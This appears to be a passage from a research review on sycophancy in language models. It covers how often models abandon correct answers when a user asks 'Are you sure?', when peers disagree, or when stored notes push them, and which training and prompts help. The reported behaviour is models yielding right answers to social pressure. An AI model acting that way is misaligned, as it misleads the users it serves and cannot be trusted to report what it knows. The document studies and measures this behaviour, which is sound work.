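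Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives the general rule. If *a* is the share of answers that are right at first, *c* the rate of mending wrong answers and *k* the rate of abandoning right ones, challenging every answer helps only when

a < c / (c + k).

If a model corrects 40% of its wrong answers after critique (c) and changes 20% of its right answers to wrong ones (k), its score rises only if its initial accuracy is below 67%. On 100 questions, a model that starts with 50 right answers would gain 10, while one that starts with 90 would lose 14. The same rates can therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one, because the strong model has more right answers to lose.

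Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 answers right, drops every answer a critic rejects, and corrects 40% of the wrong ones it drops. If the critic rejects only the 30 wrong answers, the model gains 12 right answers and loses none. If the critic also rejects more than 12 of the 70 right answers, the model ends up with fewer right answers than it started with.

Lee tested a case close to the first example. Qwen3-8B answered about 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly, and a simulated user replied to every answer, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When the model could write up to 1,024 tokens in response, it abandoned 12.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.1% of its wrong ones, which raised accuracy by 3.8 points. With a limit of 96 tokens, it abandoned 13.0% and corrected only 21.8%, and accuracy fell by 2.6 points.

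This probably overstates the value of the challenge. The model first answered with a single letter and no reasoning, so the long reply was its first chance to work through the question. Simply asking it to think the question through might have helped as much, but Lee didn't test this.

### How often models give up right answers

Sycophancy under criticism became a common research subject in 2023. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment from that year in which models changed 46% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?", averaged over ten models and seven tasks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues published *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* the same year. According to *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), they challenged models' correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." They found that people, and the preference models used in training, often prefer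 a well-written sycophantic answer. Many researchers therefore blame preference training for sycophancy.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) checked whether preference training explains why models abandon right answers, by testing three small open models after each stage of training. One test countered right answers with rebuttals ranging from simple disagreement to arguments with citations. OLMo 3 7B gave up right answers 78.4% of the time before it had any training as an assistant, 60.5% after learning from example answers, and 63.8% after preference training. In the other two models, preference training lowered the rate. Preference training may still encourage flattery, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason these models abandon right answers.

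A single rate of changed answers can be misleading because it combines corrections with cases where the model gives up a right answer. *SycEval*, a 2025 benchmark, found sycophancy in about 58% of cases, but according to *PARROT* (2025), most of those cases were changes from wrong answers to right ones.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) reports the most detailed test of current models, with about 760,000 short conversations across eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each conversation contained a question, an answer, one line of pushback and a request to answer again. A matching conversation left out the pushback, so the researchers could subtract the changes in answers that happen without it.

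On moral questions, the models that changed their answers most when a user stated the opposite opinion weren't generally the ones that changed most when a user only questioned the answer. Compared with matching control conversations, GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38.1 percentage points more often when a user stated a fairly confident opinion, but only 4.7 points more often after a mild challenge. Both kinds of pushback had effects nearly 40 points larger on questions where a model's own answers varied than on questions it always answered the same way.

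Huang and Zhang also tested six of the models on arithmetic, where they could tell good changes from bad ones. When a user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones. Under most kinds of civil pushback, it redid the calculation in 70–91% of its replies, and about nine in ten of those replies reached the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any work, and gave up right answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, so they may do better in ordinary use.

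### Pressure from other models

Some experiments replace the critic with "peers", which are scripted messages from other models. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 open models this way. When one peer stated a wrong answer, the models gave up 11.2% of their right answers on the MMLU exam. When four peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models gave up 22.8% of their right answers on MMLU and 71.0% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts.

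A short argument for the wrong answer raised the MMLU figure only to 24.9%, and expressing great certainty lowered it to 18.6%. Some of the right answers were lucky guesses, which a model has little basis for keeping. Answers that the models had already kept against one wrong peer were less likely to be guesses, but the models still gave up 14.7% of them on MMLU.

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four small models the answers of six peers. The models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when the peers were divided, and 62.9% when the peers were unanimously wrong. Unanimously correct peers raised the share of wrong answers that the models corrected by less, from 32.7% to 51.5%. The two increases aren't quite comparable, because the questions a model gets wrong at first are usually harder.

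The averages hide large differences between the models. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 98.2% of its wrong answers when its peers were right, but abandoned 95.5% of its right answers when its peers were wrong. Gemma-2-9B corrected 5.0% and abandoned 18.4%. A test with only correct peers would make Qwen look very good at learning from feedback, even though it was copying almost everything it read.

### Why tests of feedback miss this

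The teachers in LLF-Bench and in Jiang and colleagues' experiment are well informed, and Xu and colleagues' theory assumes feedback without systematic errors.

Cumulative accuracy also hides the problem, because the conversation usually stops at the first right answer, before the model can change it.

Training on conversations in which criticism always follows a wrong answer could teach a model to treat criticism as proof of error. In RL2F, Klissarov and colleagues' training method, the teacher comments only after a wrong answer, so repeating the answer can't earn the reward, but changing it might. A model that understands the comment will earn more reward than one that just changes its answer, but neither practises defending a right answer against a mistaken teacher.

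Klissarov and colleagues observe that, because of this setup, the mere presence of feedback "can be interpreted as an augmented reward observation". They leave sycophancy to further studies. A fairly easy test would be to give the model false critiques of its correct answers, before and after RL2F training, and compare how many of those answers it abandons.

Some models seem to treat criticism as proof of error. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 abandoned 20% of its right answers when asked "Are you sure?", though the sample was small (four of 20 answers). In further tests on GPT-5.2 and an older GPT-4 model, telling the model that its previous answer was wrong caused such changes, while critiquing its reasoning without saying so caused none.

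A critic that has been given the correct answer can still explain it badly. *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025) found that critics sometimes kept their mistaken view after seeing the correct answer. Each critic was therefore required to restate the correct answer and give its verdict before explaining, though the explanation could still be wrong even when the verdict was right.

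### Training models to judge a critique

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models on equal numbers of examples in which the model should change its answer and in which it should keep it. Two small models debated trivia questions. At each turn, the software generated several possible replies, continued the debate from each, and scored each reply by how many right answers it and its continuations contained. Training then favoured the higher-scoring replies.

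The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 70B on new debates of the same kind.

| Training | Other speaker is wrong | Other speaker is right | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Only examples of accepting | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Only examples of resisting | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Balanced training kept the gain from good feedback and greatly reduced the harm from bad feedback. Before this training, the model's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 73.1% to 40.1% when a user asked whether it was sure. Afterward, accuracy stayed at about 73%.

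The examples of accepting taught the model to change its answer only when the other speaker was right, much as RL2F does. Yet after training on these examples alone, the model adopted false claims 85.8% of the time, up from 60.8%, on a separate test in which a persuader argued for them. This is the closest evidence that learning only from good critics can make a model gullible. It isn't conclusive, because the training method differed from RL2F and the trained model's accuracy fell less than the original model's when a user asked "Are you sure?"

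Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could also predict 96% of the time whether a smaller model with balanced training would change its answer, mainly from the probabilities it gave to that answer and to the alternative. Relying on these probabilities is a sensible way to weigh a claim about trivia, but a model that is confidently wrong will still reject a good correction.

Other attempts have been less successful. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small models to resist unsupported pushback, to accept a reference note with good evidence, or to do both. On one fact-checking test, training Llama 3.1 8B only to resist made it yield to unsupported pushback less often, by 32.9 points, but also made it accept good evidence less often, by 53.7 points. Training for both goals failed to improve both in seven of the 16 combinations of model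 and test.

In this experiment, the evidence always supported the right answer and the pushback never did, so even a model that did well on both goals might have learned only to trust reference notes and distrust users. A stricter test would include misleading notes and users who are right.

Newer training methods also distinguish correcting a wrong answer from abandoning a right one. *ReCrit* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that treats these as different outcomes. *Critique-RL* (2025) instead trains the critic, first to tell right answers from wrong ones and then to give helpful advice.

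### What prompts can do

Prompts mostly make a model more or less willing to change its answer, whether or not that answer is right. Hussain and Nielbo compared five prompts that asked for an immediate answer. One that told the model to reflect raised the share of right answers the model kept on MMLU by 7.9 points, but lowered the share of correct peer answers it accepted by 15.3 points. To avoid this trade-off, they wrote another prompt that told the model to decide on the merits and to change its answer only for a reason it could name. That prompt raised the share of right answers kept by 4.9 points, but still lowered the share of correct peer answers accepted by 10.7 points.

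Asking the models to work through the problem first did better on subjects such as mathematics and physics, where they could often derive the answer. They kept 7.2 points more of their right answers and accepted 9.6 points more of their peers' correct ones. Neither figure changed much on subjects that depend on memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6's recalculations fit this pattern, since a model that can check an answer doesn't have to decide whom to trust. Hussain and Nielbo expect that searching for information or running a tool would help similarly where reasoning can't, but they didn't test this.

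### When false feedback lasts

Saved notes can carry a false comment into later conversations, and they can distort a model's judgement even when they come from harmless conversations. *The Memory Trap* (2026) tested current models with notes that emphasised rigour. Without the notes, the models wrongly found flaws in at most 4% of sound arguments. With them, Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 64.5%. Notes that emphasised empathy had the opposite effect. When the user preferred the weaker of two poems, Sonnet 5 chose it in 84.0% of cases, up from 52.5%.

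A false correction in the weights is harder to remove than such a note. Tayal and colleagues point out that changes to the weights affect all later interactions.

Self-distillation could train a user's error into a model. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model gives the correct year for an event a probability of 0.9, but this falls to 0.3 when the prompt includes a user's comment insisting on a different year. SDPO would then give the correct year an advantage of log(0.3/0.9), or about −1.1, and training would make the model less likely to give that year to any user. SDPO learns little from comments that barely change a model's probabilities, so a model that is easily swayed in conversation is also more likely to learn false feedback during training.

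Scoring answers offers some protection against wrong critiques. Song and colleagues' version of self-distillation, for example, uses scores to train the model against revisions that turn a right answer into a wrong one. But this requires software that can mark the answer, and most of what users say in ordinary conversations can't be checked this way.

No one seems to have directly measured how many false corrections it takes to change a deployed model's answers, or how easily developers can reverse the damage. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that new feedback can reverse a preference, but somebody first has to notice that the model has learned something false. A developer who trains on users' comments could keep a set of questions that the model already answers correctly, and test the model on them after every update.
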